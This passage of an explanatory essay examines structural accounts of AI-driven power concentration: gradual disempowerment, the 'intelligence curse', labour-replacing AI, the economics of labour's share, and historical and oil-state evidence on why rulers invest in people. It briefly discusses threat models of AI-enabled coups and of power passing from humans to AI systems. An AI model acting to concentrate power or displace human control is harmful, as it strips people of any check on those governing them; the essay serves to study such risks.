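# Structural accounts of AI power concentration and the case against ranking actors

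## What a structural account of AI and power is, and how it differs from a ranking

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power ask both who is most likely to take power with AI and what would push anyone in that position to take it. Power concentration means that a small group gains large, unchecked power over everyone else. It comes in degrees, and the world is still some way from the extreme. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

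Asking who is most likely to take power leads to a ranking of actors, which orders named people, offices, companies or states by how likely they are to concentrate power with AI. The concern is usually a power grab, meaning a deliberate, illegitimate seizure of power by identifiable people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to stage a coup, gives a short list of the most likely plotters: leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. Because it lists offices rather than named individuals, the ranking is already partly structural. It implies that something about these offices makes a power grab more likely, whoever holds them.

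A structural account attributes the danger to the incentives attached to positions, regardless of who holds them. Two texts from 2025 made this case at length. In January, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they could not run without them. They distinguish explicit alignment, meaning deliberate control such as voting, from implicit alignment, which comes from an institution's need for human participation, and they expect AI to weaken both. As a result, humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and states even without a takeover, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

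In April 2025, Drago and Laine gave a more economic version in *The Intelligence Curse*. They claim that "powerful actors", meaning large organisations such as states, corporations and bureaucracies, lose their incentive to invest in people once AI does the work. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse growth, institutions or political freedom. Their main comparison is with the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and takes little tax from its people's work. Much of the argument in both texts depends on how far a ruler or a firm needs people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

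### What makes an explanation structural

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) takes up a classroom example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel (1981). An instructor decides in advance that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. She got it because her final was the best in the class, not just because it was original and thoughtful, since ten of her classmates could have written finals like that and still received Bs. The instructor's rule explains why only one person got an A, and Mary's talent and effort have no bearing on that.

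Garfinkel makes the point in terms of the alternatives an explanation has to rule out. If each of the fifty students could get any of three grades independently, there would be 3<sup>50</sup> possible results, roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The instructor's rule leaves about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, fewer than one in 200 million, all with exactly one A. Someone who explains the single A by how the students happened to perform starts from the wrong set of possibilities.

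Haslanger connects this with the difference between an office and an officeholder. An explanation of what an office does to whoever fills it can leave out most facts about the holder, which makes the explanation more stable. Her example is a dog treat stuffed into a ball that rolls into a gully. The treat would have landed there even if she had thrown the ball higher or with a spin, so "it was in the ball" is a more useful explanation than a trace of the treat's path through the air. It also shows that one could intervene by catching the ball. But this sort of explanation omits detail, so it is of little use to anyone who wants to know exactly how this throw went.

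For AI, the ambitions of a particular president or chief executive are like Mary's exam, and the incentives facing anyone in the office are like the grading rule. A ranking and a structural account can therefore both be true. A certain head of state could be the person most likely to seize power, and it could also be that anyone in that office would be tempted to.

The analogy slightly overstates the strength of structural accounts, though, because a grading rule fixes the number of As, whereas an incentive only makes an outcome more likely. Drago and Laine acknowledge that the pull of incentives is "not absolute" and that cultures, governments and institutions have a great deal of inertia. The instructor also chose the grading rule and could drop it next term, so even a good structural explanation leaves open whether somebody is responsible for the structure.

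### Accident, misuse and structure

The word "structural" entered AI policy through a short article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which a later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, credits with introducing the idea. At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this sorting stops at the last link of the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how existing incentives shape what people do with the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking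 timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start and widen the war even though the trains ran as intended.

The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ on how much changing one person's behaviour would reduce the risk. An analyst of misuse looks for a malicious individual whose motives or access could be different, and an analyst of accidents looks for an engineer who could have been more careful. In both cases, a change in that person's behaviour would reduce the risk substantially. In their structural perspective, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would have little effect on the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

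Real cases do not fit neatly into one category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash, and early commentary blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was partly an accident, partly a bad decision and partly a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues more generally that a category reserved for risks where structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries.

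In their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss nuclear deterrence more than power concentration. They mention labour displacement in half a sentence, as something that could follow if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour. By 2025, the same structural vocabulary had become central to the debate about power. The 80,000 Hours profile lists AI replacing human workers, and feedback loops that open large gaps in capability, as structural forces that might be very strong and hard to change.

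### Three reasons for not ranking

Someone who sets rankings aside may think that the actors are replaceable, that no single actor brings about the outcome, or that nobody knows enough to rank them. These are separate claims with different practical consequences.

Replaceability is the degree to which another actor would do the same if one actor were removed or restrained. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this idea when they describe decision-makers under pressure to reduce human involvement: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Drago and Laine make the same argument to an imagined chief executive who is reluctant to fire junior staff when a cheaper AI system outperforms them. They write that a firm that keeps its junior staff "will be crushed by competition" that fires them. They add that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could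 fall behind states that did not.

The strength of this argument depends on how long "eventually" is. A leader who holds out for ten years before a rival displaces them has made a difference for ten years, and in a fast transition that could be the period that matters. How easily an actor can be replaced also depends on their position. A firm in a crowded market may have dozens of competitors ready to do what it refuses to do, but a general who refuses to join a coup may have no willing replacement.

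To say that an outcome has no author is to say that no one intended it. Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment can happen without any deliberate action by AI systems, "simply by individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Zwetsloot and Dafoe had earlier pointed to climate change, segregation and war as harms that can arise "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them to". Rohin Shah, commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, similarly says that to him the word "structural" suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

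Whether anyone intended an outcome is a separate question from whether the person who brought it about was replaceable, as Mary's class shows. Any of several students might have earned the A, so the winner was replaceable, but whoever earned it was trying to. Likewise, a coup by whichever officer moved first would have replaceable plotters who clearly intended it. Drago and Laine's account depends much less on the outcome being unintended than Kulveit and colleagues' does. In Drago and Laine's account, states and companies deliberately pursue territory, profit and security, even if none of them plans the combined effect.

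Another possibility is that actors differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but nobody can tell by how much. Neither of the two main structural texts bases its case on this kind of ignorance. The nearest support is in Hadshar's announcement of her profile, *New 80k problem profile*. She reports that among people who worry mostly about deliberate power-seeking, some chiefly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state, and she tells readers not to take the profile as "an authoritative, consensus view". Disagreement among specialists in a young field is weak evidence that a ranking is impossible, but it does suggest that any current ranking deserves little confidence.

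Better evidence would remove only the last of these reasons. If the only problem is ignorance, researchers should work on a better ranking. But if the actors are replaceable, even a perfectly accurate ranking would do little to prevent the outcome, because restraining the top-ranked actor would let the next one take its place.

### A few humans in power, or none

Structural writers also have two end states in mind that readers often confuse, one where a few humans hold all the power and one where humans hold none.

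Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate often concerns AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and ask readers to also consider that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems at the expense of humans generally. In their account of the state, politicians might still appear to decide while relying on AI systems to advise them on what to legislate, draft the text and even tell them what the law is. Neither citizens nor politicians would then control high-level decisions. A ranking could still put a head of state at the top, even though that person had lost power.

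Drago and Laine describe both end states and a milder one. Their best case is a richer, more unequal and static version of Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires has nearly unlimited power. In the worst, humanity goes extinct, possibly because the economy has slowly come to favour the power of AI over human prosperity. They expect the powerful actors to be under human control "at least for a while", which suggests that rule by a few could be a stage on the way to rule by none. According to a note added to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay they reworked for the series, the essay's main concerns are humanity's collective position, the potential for social change and human agency, rather than inequality between humans.

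Only rule by a few humans counts as power concentration in the sense defined above, and a ranking of human actors could identify the eventual winner only in that case. To distinguish it from humans losing control altogether, one can check whether the people at the top can still overrule the systems that act for them and enforce the decision. The two outcomes also call for different remedies. AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly would close off one route to humans losing control, but they would also suit a would-be autocrat. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, AI systems under successful control do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do.

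### Labour-replacing AI

Both end states become possible when people's work stops mattering to those in charge. Drago and Laine write that this would result from labour-replacing AI, which they define as AI, with robotics where needed, that does most economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people. Human effort would then have almost no market value across the vast majority of tasks that now earn a wage. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI's well-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because a system could outperform people and still cost too much to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues do not need such a threshold, because in their account many small substitutions could add up to the same loss of influence without any single transformative advance.

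Current systems are moving quickly towards labour-replacing AI on desk work but do not yet meet the definition. In April 2025 Drago and Laine cited a finding by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. They expected work that needs long-term planning to take longer to automate, and they thought robotics looked further away than AGI.

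## The intelligence curse: why rulers might stop investing in people

Rulers and companies spend money on people partly because they get something back. Drago and Laine argue that labour-replacing AI would end this exchange. Their argument has four steps:

1. Powerful actors look after people because people bring them a return, in taxes or profits, or because people affect their hold on power.
2. Labour-replacing AI removes most of the return.
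3. It also makes votes, strikes and revolts less of a threat to whoever is in charge.
4. Powerful actors therefore invest less in people.

*The Intelligence Curse* lists schools and universities, roads, courts that protect property, free speech, support for small firms and social safety nets as investments that states make in their people. A state funded by taxes on its people's output collects more when they produce more, so some of this spending pays for itself. The spending also gives citizens skills and earnings to bargain with. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms do their engineers' laundry because an unhappy engineer can leave for a competitor.

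Drago and Laine write that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". Their argument also holds under a weaker assumption. A ruler who felt some goodwill towards citizens could still cut their schooling once it stopped bringing in revenue, as long as revenue had been a large enough part of the reason for funding it.

Drago and Laine expect that after automation, states will get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that supply and use them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine treat a shift towards an oil state's revenue mix as a sign that the curse is taking hold.

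Drago and Laine also answer two common doubts about whether investing in people would stop bringing a return. The first is that people will always want humans in certain jobs, such as teaching. They accept that parents may want human teachers, but they think a state with no use for educated workers would have little reason to fund schools. The second is that companies need customers. They reply that states, firms and very rich individuals have goals of their own and can buy from each other, so a landlord or an energy company could prosper while a cafe chain closed.

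The loss of political leverage is easiest to see with strikes, which hurt employers because work stops. If AI can do the work, it continues. Drago and Laine also expect AI surveillance to spot nearly all major threats to a regime and cheap drones to defeat armed uprisings. They add that a regime that bought off its people after a scare could later return to repression. They are less definite about votes. The social contract chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* ties citizens' power to remove leaders to the leaders' dependence on them for an economy and an army, which implies that elections would lose force too. But Drago and Laine also call democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse and expect autocracies to succumb, so their argument leaves the outcome for democracies open.

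### Pyramid replacement

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop needing their most junior employees first, then those at each level above. They call this pyramid replacement, because a large white-collar firm has many junior employees and few executives. Such a firm hires graduates every year, trains them and gives them its simplest tasks, and some eventually rise to manage newer recruits.

Suppose an AI system could do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Drago and Laine think few firms would fire everyone at once, because the system would still have glitches and mass layoffs look bad. Most would hire fewer graduates instead. As the systems improved, firms would stop hiring at entry level and hire fewer people one level up. By then they would employ many people they did not need, and a recession or a bad quarter would give them a reason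 to lay those people off. Managers would lose their jobs next, until only the top executives remained, directing a large number of AI systems. In the final stage, which Drago and Laine describe as their most speculative, some boards would replace the executives too.

They list obstacles that could slow this down, such as regulation, unions, sceptical managers and high costs. They also expect it to be uneven. Software companies could automate most of their work after one or two more leaps in AI performance, while industries that depend on prestige or personal relationships would keep their senior people for longer.

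The order in which jobs disappear matters for the wider argument because firms invest mainly in their junior staff. A firm that stops hiring juniors has largely stopped investing in people, even if it keeps its experienced staff. Total employment could look healthy for years. The early stages are reversible, because a firm that trained no juniors and then found that AI could not do senior work would have to start hiring again.

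### A ruler's calculation

A simple rule, which is illustrative and does not come from Drago and Laine, makes the argument easier to test. A ruler invests in a citizen if

t·Δy + v ≥ c

where t is the tax rate, Δy is the extra output the citizen produces because of the investment, v is what the citizen's support is worth to the ruler and c is the cost. All the amounts cover the same period, such as a working life.

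Suppose schooling costs 10,000, the tax rate is 0.3 and schooling adds 50,000 to what the citizen produces. The ruler gets back 15,000 in tax and should pay for the schooling even if the citizen's support is worth nothing. If AI cuts the extra output to 5,000, the ruler gets back only 1,500, and the citizen's support would have to be worth at least 8,500 to justify the expense. Schooling stops paying for itself in tax once the extra output falls below about 33,300, a drop of a third.

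A ruler with a limited budget would also compare schooling with other uses of the money. If spending 10,000 on data centres brought in 20,000, the ruler would choose them over schooling that returned 15,000 for the same cost, even if people could still produce as much as before. But AI could also make schooling cheaper. If it cut the cost to 1,000, even a return of 1,500 would justify the spending.

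Economists disagree about how far the return on investing in people would fall. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that once robots and computers can do everything workers do, the share of income going to the owners of capital will rise to 100%. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calls this a knife-edge case. He argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people, so that humans have no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital accumulates without limit. Capital can keep accumulating only if its return stays above what savers require, perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks it quite possible that capital's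 share would climb to 50%, 60% or 70% and settle there.

This objection works better against Trammell and Patel than against the intelligence curse. In the example, the ruler's motive to fund schools weakens long before people's work becomes worthless. But a falling labour share does not by itself weaken that motive, because the ruler taxes earnings, not labour's share of output. If output triples while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, total pay rises by half. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) makes the same point formally for a competitive economy, where average wages can rise while labour's share falls.

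*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives figures for a more drastic case. In its "techno-optimist" scenario, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income, labour's share falls to 22.9% and the economy grows by 10% a year. A transfer of 5.3% of GDP would keep workers as a whole on the income path they would have had without AI. Without the transfer, they would therefore earn 22.9% of GDP when they needed 28.2%, a shortfall of about 19%. If the gain from schooling shrank in the same proportion, the ruler in the example would still get back about 12,200 on an outlay of 10,000. The curse therefore requires the gain from educating an additional person to collapse, and even a large fall in labour's share is not enough to ensure that. The gain could also collapse while average pay held up, if a few scarce skills earned most of the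 money.

There are also reasons to expect human work to stay valuable for some time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes production as a chain with weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and large gains come only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Long (2026) goes further in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, a post for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline.

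Long was replying to an argument that Korinek and Lockwood (2026) made in *The future of tax policy*, written for the Brookings Institution. They expect AI to reduce demand for human labour, so the main tax burden will have to move away from labour. That would protect public revenue, but it would also give the state less reason to care what its citizens earn. A state that solved its revenue problem by taxing AI firms could afford schools more easily than before, but would gain less from building them. Whether it built them would then depend mostly on v, the value of people's support.

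### Did rulers grant rights because they needed people?

If rulers have only ever invested in people whose work or support they needed, they are unlikely to keep investing in people they no longer need. Several well-known accounts of European history tend to explain rulers' past investment this way.

Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built modern states largely as a by-product of preparing for war. They needed money, supplies and soldiers, which their subjects resisted handing over, and the resulting bargains gave subjects claims on the state. In an earlier essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly noted that many newer states had received their weapons and military expertise from abroad, so their rulers had less need to bargain at home and their armed forces faced fewer constraints. This second argument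 may be more relevant to the intelligence curse, because an automated army would also give rulers military force that did not depend on the population.

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi argues that rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can, but are limited by the bargaining power of those who hold resources, the cost of monitoring and collection, and how much the rulers value the future. Forcing every taxpayer to pay is expensive, so rulers want what she called quasi-voluntary compliance, where people pay without direct force because they expect the ruler to keep promises and other people to pay too, but can be punished if they don't pay. AI could affect this bargain even if people kept their jobs, because a state that could cheaply observe every transaction would need less consent to collect the same tax.

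Military history provides more specific evidence. Scheve and Stasavage, in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not. Ticchi and Vindigni, in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), extended the link to the vote with a model in which conscripts fight hard only if they have something to gain, and an elite can make its promises of later rewards credible by sharing political power. Drago and Laine describe a similar, much older pattern. Bronze was scarce, so it armed a small chariot-riding elite, whereas iron could equip whole armies, and economic inequality fell after iron spread.

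The link seems weaker in the other direction. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. These cases show that a right can outlast one of the needs that helped create it, but they are only a partial test, because both states still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

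Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, models the economic side without voting or revolution. A small elite can either seize what everyone else has or put it into a public good that benefits all. People who expect seizure produce nothing. The elite cannot credibly promise to leave them alone, so it has to change its own incentives, which it can do by giving some outsiders secure property rights. Seized resources are then split among more people, while the public good is worth as much to each person as before. Once the elite has at least 1/G members, where G is how much public good one unit of resources produces, it prefers the public good. Those still outside the elite see this and start to invest.

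Suppose there are 100 people, an elite of 10 and G = 0.05, so the elite must grow to 20. Let M be what each outsider owns without any effort and Y what each would produce if safe from seizure. Without reform, each member of the elite takes 90M/10, or 9M. With reform, each gets 80 × 0.05 × (Y + M), or 4(Y + M), from the public good. The elite gains from reform only if Y is at least 1.25M. It therefore has less reason to extend rights when there is more wealth that nobody had to work for, or when other people's effort produces less. Labour-replacing AI would have the second effect. But property rights cannot be withdrawn in this model, so it better explains why an elite might refuse to extend rights than why it would take existing ones away.

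Agustina Paglayan's research on schooling is the most direct challenge to the historical premise. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she found from data on 109 countries over 200 years that democratisation had, on average, little or no effect on primary school enrolment. State-controlled primary schooling appeared almost a century before democracy, and in three-quarters of the countries that democratised, most children already had access to it. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she argues that rulers in Europe and Latin America often expanded schooling after internal violence because frightened elites wanted children to learn obedience. In Chile, for instance, the central government expanded primary schooling in rebel areas after the civil war of 1859.

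These findings undermine the idea that states built schools mainly to get more productive taxpayers. They fit the other half of Drago and Laine's first premise much better, since teaching a population to obey affects a ruler's hold on power. In terms of the investment rule, many rulers seem to have paid for schools because of v, with Δy as an added benefit. So the loss of tax revenue might matter less than Drago and Laine suppose. This is only mildly reassuring, because a ruler who wants obedience may find surveillance cheaper than teachers, and a school that exists to produce obedience would not protect pupils much from that ruler.

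Ideas are another rival explanation for why states came to care more about their people. Drago and Laine themselves name Enlightenment liberalism and growing affluence alongside incentives. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is hard to explain by incentives alone. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), put its cost at nearly 2% of national income a year for about sixty years. But they also traced the campaign to religious reformers whose support both main parties wanted, so moral conviction still influenced policy partly through votes.

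The history supports a weaker premise than Drago and Laine's. Being needed has repeatedly given people more bargaining power with their rulers, but rulers have also spent heavily on people for fear of disorder and sometimes on principle. No past society shows what happens when rulers need their people neither as workers nor as soldiers. Oil states come closest, though even they have needed some of their people's labour.

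### Would a little benevolence be enough?

Someone very rich can look after others at almost no cost. Suppose a government with revenue of 100 billion gives away 1% of it purely out of kindness. Each of its ten million citizens would get 100. If AI multiplied its revenue by a hundred, the same 1% would give each citizen 10,000, enough to pay for the schooling in the earlier example even if the government got nothing back.

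The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, that if humans stay in control of such a rich economy, a very small tax would let everyone live in great material comfort, and private charity could also pay for it. The cost estimate in Marginal Revolution is 5.3% of GDP, which is less than many rich countries already spend on public pensions.

But the money may not reach everyone. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy with and without automation. In one optimistic case, automation raises total consumption by about 18% and the capital stock by about 63%, but the paper still finds that poor, low-skilled households may not benefit unless ownership is broad or the state makes transfers. Mowshowitz doubts that greater wealth will make people much more generous, because support for a generous welfare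 state seems to him to be shrinking.

Drago and Laine reply that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power. The first point is not very convincing. Rulers would have to be greedy enough to begrudge even a sliver of an enormous income, and plenty of rich people give away more than that. The second point is stronger. Rulers could withdraw their support as easily as they provide it, and the citizens who live on it would have no means of objecting. Affluence therefore makes mass poverty less likely but does little about power concentration, because a comfortable population could still have no way to check the people who support it.

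### Votes after work

If citizens of a democracy could still vote for redistribution, they would not have to rely on kindness. Trammell and Patel think that AI should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, and that reason for limiting taxes would disappear. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than pay.

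Trammell and Patel attribute to Acemoglu and Robinson the view that industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. The worry is that losing this power could undo democracy. Trammell and Patel answer that people can also have power because they are able to destroy, not only because production needs them, and that AI may spread destructive capacity widely. They hope that, with some imagination, people could keep enough of this power to demand a say in how laws are written. They compare keeping it to staying physically fit, which used to be a by-product of work and now takes deliberate exercise.

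It is hard to picture an institution that would maintain citizens' political power the way a gym maintains physical strength. Trammell and Patel do not describe one in any detail, and a constitution that relied on citizens being able to threaten each other with engineered viruses would be frightening to live under. Mowshowitz endorses Kulveit's reply that humans' share of useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero, so their threats would stop working and they would lose control of the state.

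Still, formal votes have some force that doesn't depend on voters being useful. Officials, judges and soldiers follow election results partly because they expect everyone else to, and that expectation could last long after the economy changed. It would be most at risk once AI systems had replaced the officials and soldiers too, because whoever directed those systems would no longer need many people to accept the result.

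### Who owns the capital

People who do not work could still have an income, and perhaps some influence, if they owned shares in the automated economy. Drago and Laine expect ownership to entrench today's hierarchy instead. They argue that talent is now hard to buy. An investor may be unable to recognise an exceptional mathematician, there are few of them to find, and the best may care more about mathematics than about the salary. Anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of an equally able AI system, which has no vocation it would rather pursue. They conclude that money would buy results more easily than ever, while people who start with talent and no money would lose their main route upwards. A venture capital fund might run hundreds of AI-led start-ups without seeking any human founders. Those who held significant capital at the start would then have a permanent advantage.

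Trammell and Patel argue that extra capital has so far tended to raise wages and lower the return on capital, because every additional machine needs people to run it. This has limited how far inequality could grow through saving alone. If machines no longer need people, the limit disappears, and those who save the most and earn the highest returns keep pulling ahead. Inequality is already high. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, they put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for public stock ownership. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of the population keeps about half of its wealth in housing, which contributes nothing to making or running robots.

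Governments could spread the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mentions funds that would invest in AI companies and share out the returns. It also considers tying a basic income to total output or to the capital stock, so that payments would grow with the economy. These ideas have spread beyond AI circles. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes the taxation and ownership of capital among the responses it assesses for the US federal budget.

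Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers while labour still matters. Savers who need a certain return after tax would invest less, leaving workers with less equipment and lower wages. He argues that the features of AI that Trammell and Patel stress make this effect worse. Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, that country holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this takes no more than a year.

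If Albrecht is right, heavy capital taxes do the most harm while people still have jobs, which is also when voters have the most leverage to demand them. If a country waits until labour hardly matters, the taxes hurt wages less, but the people who need them may no longer have the leverage to demand them. Gradually building a public fund while wages are still high would avoid some of this problem, since it never requires a punitive tax rate.

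Ownership also has a weakness as protection against a ruler, because a shareholder's claim is worth something only if courts enforce it. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect today's property rights to survive such a transformation. His doubt applies to the rich as well, so it counts against Drago and Laine's permanent aristocracy as much as against the hope that ordinary people could live on dividends. Wider share ownership would, however, give more people a reason to defend property in general. If a large majority held a meaningful stake in AI companies, a government that wanted to seize the small holdings would have to find a way to do so without alarming the large holders.

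### How quickly incentives turn into outcomes

Drago and Laine accept that even if every premise held, the result would only be a pressure to neglect people. They expect that pressure to prevail in the long run because of the historian Ian Morris's argument that farming pushed almost every society that adopted it towards hierarchy, and that industry later rewarded states with educated workers and prosperous consumers. Those changes took generations or longer, and much of the change came through competition between states. They are therefore poor evidence about what an existing welfare state would do in the first ten or twenty years after it stopped needing workers.

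Retired people give a rough idea of how the first years might go. They produce little taxable output, so t·Δy is close to zero for them, yet rich democracies spend large sums on their pensions and health care. They vote in large numbers, and younger workers support the system because they expect to be old one day. After automation, people would still have their votes, at least at first, but the support from workers would disappear because few would be left to pay in or look forward to retiring.

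What a state has already built also matters. Closing a school causes a visible loss and angers the parents who use it, whereas never opening one does neither. Countries that already have universal schooling, pensions and courts when they acquire labour-replacing AI would therefore start from a better position than countries that don't yet have them.

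## What oil-rich states show about rulers who do not need their people's work

An oil field can fund a government while employing very few of the country's people. Oil-dependent countries are therefore the closest example of how rulers behave when their revenue doesn't depend on their citizens' work. A rent is the part of a price that exceeds the cost of production, and with oil it can be most of the price. In 1970, Hossein Mahdavy wrote the first modern study of states that depend on rents, known as rentier states, focusing mostly on Iran. The idea spread after Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State* (1987).

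Rentier state theory starts from the kind of bargaining over taxes that Tilly and Levi described. A government that sells oil can mostly avoid this bargaining. Scholars broadly agree that such a government has less need to answer to its citizens, but they make opposite predictions about whether it will look after them.

Beblawi and Luciani expected rulers to keep their people quiet with generous welfare. Terry Lynn Karl described similar spending in democratic Venezuela before Hugo Chávez in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997). Formal models of elite behaviour predict neglect instead, and Eibl and Hertog give two reasons in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023). Schools and clinics raise growth and so tax revenue, which an oil-funded elite hardly needs. They also make citizens better at organising against that elite.

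In the ruler's calculation from the previous section, the tax return t·Δy is close to zero under both predictions. They differ on v, the value of people's support, which is high for a ruler who needs to buy loyalty and can be negative for one who fears educated subjects.

### Oil and democracy

Michael Ross tested the political side of the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, he found that states that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. He suggested that their governments used low taxes and patronage to reduce demands for democracy and spent more on security forces. He also thought that oil wealth could leave fewer people in industrial and service jobs, which tend to lead workers to demand a say in government.

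Something other than oil could explain this correlation. A country with weak institutions might stay authoritarian and also fail to develop any industry besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. They studied 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy scores seemed to fall in eight of them, rose in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. In their statistical model of 163 countries, more oil income went with more democracy.

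Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and objected that it lacked a proper comparison group. Comparing Venezuela only with its own past cannot show how democratic it would have become without oil. Oil-reliant states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil did so much faster.

They also pointed out that for most of those two centuries governments had little oil money. No country produced even $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s a handful of international companies took most of the oil rents in non-Western countries. Governments then nationalised the oil fields or renegotiated the contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

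The timing fits. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as countries without it. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, or five times as often if "significant" means at least $500 of oil per person.

The size of the effect is less certain. In Andersen and Ross's baseline model, which puts the break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. Moving the break to 1984 raises this to 4.7 points. They think the model understates the effect because it averages autocracies and democracies together, while other studies find the effect only in autocracies. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

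Scholars disagree partly about what the resource curse is. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some scholars claim oil helps autocracies last longer, while others claim it makes governments in general more stable, and that each idea can be measured in several ways. The claim about autocracies has better support. Since about 1980, oil money seems to have helped existing autocrats stay in power.

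In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), the economist Brock Smith studied major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been resource-rich before. The discoveries raised income per person and education levels, and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions.

Most other studies have found that resource-rich states do worse on health and schooling. However, Eibl and Hertog point out that most of these studies control for GDP, which oil inflates. If oil lifted a poor country's GDP per person from $3,000 to $20,000, a study that controls for GDP would compare it with a manufacturing country at $20,000. The oil-rich country would look neglectful even if its clinics were much better than they would have been without oil.

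On average, oil seems to have done more harm to people's political rights than to their living standards. That counts against the bleakest version of the intelligence curse, in which most people lose their schools and their income, but it fits a milder version in which they live fairly well and have no say in how they are governed.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The states behind these averages differ enormously. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979.

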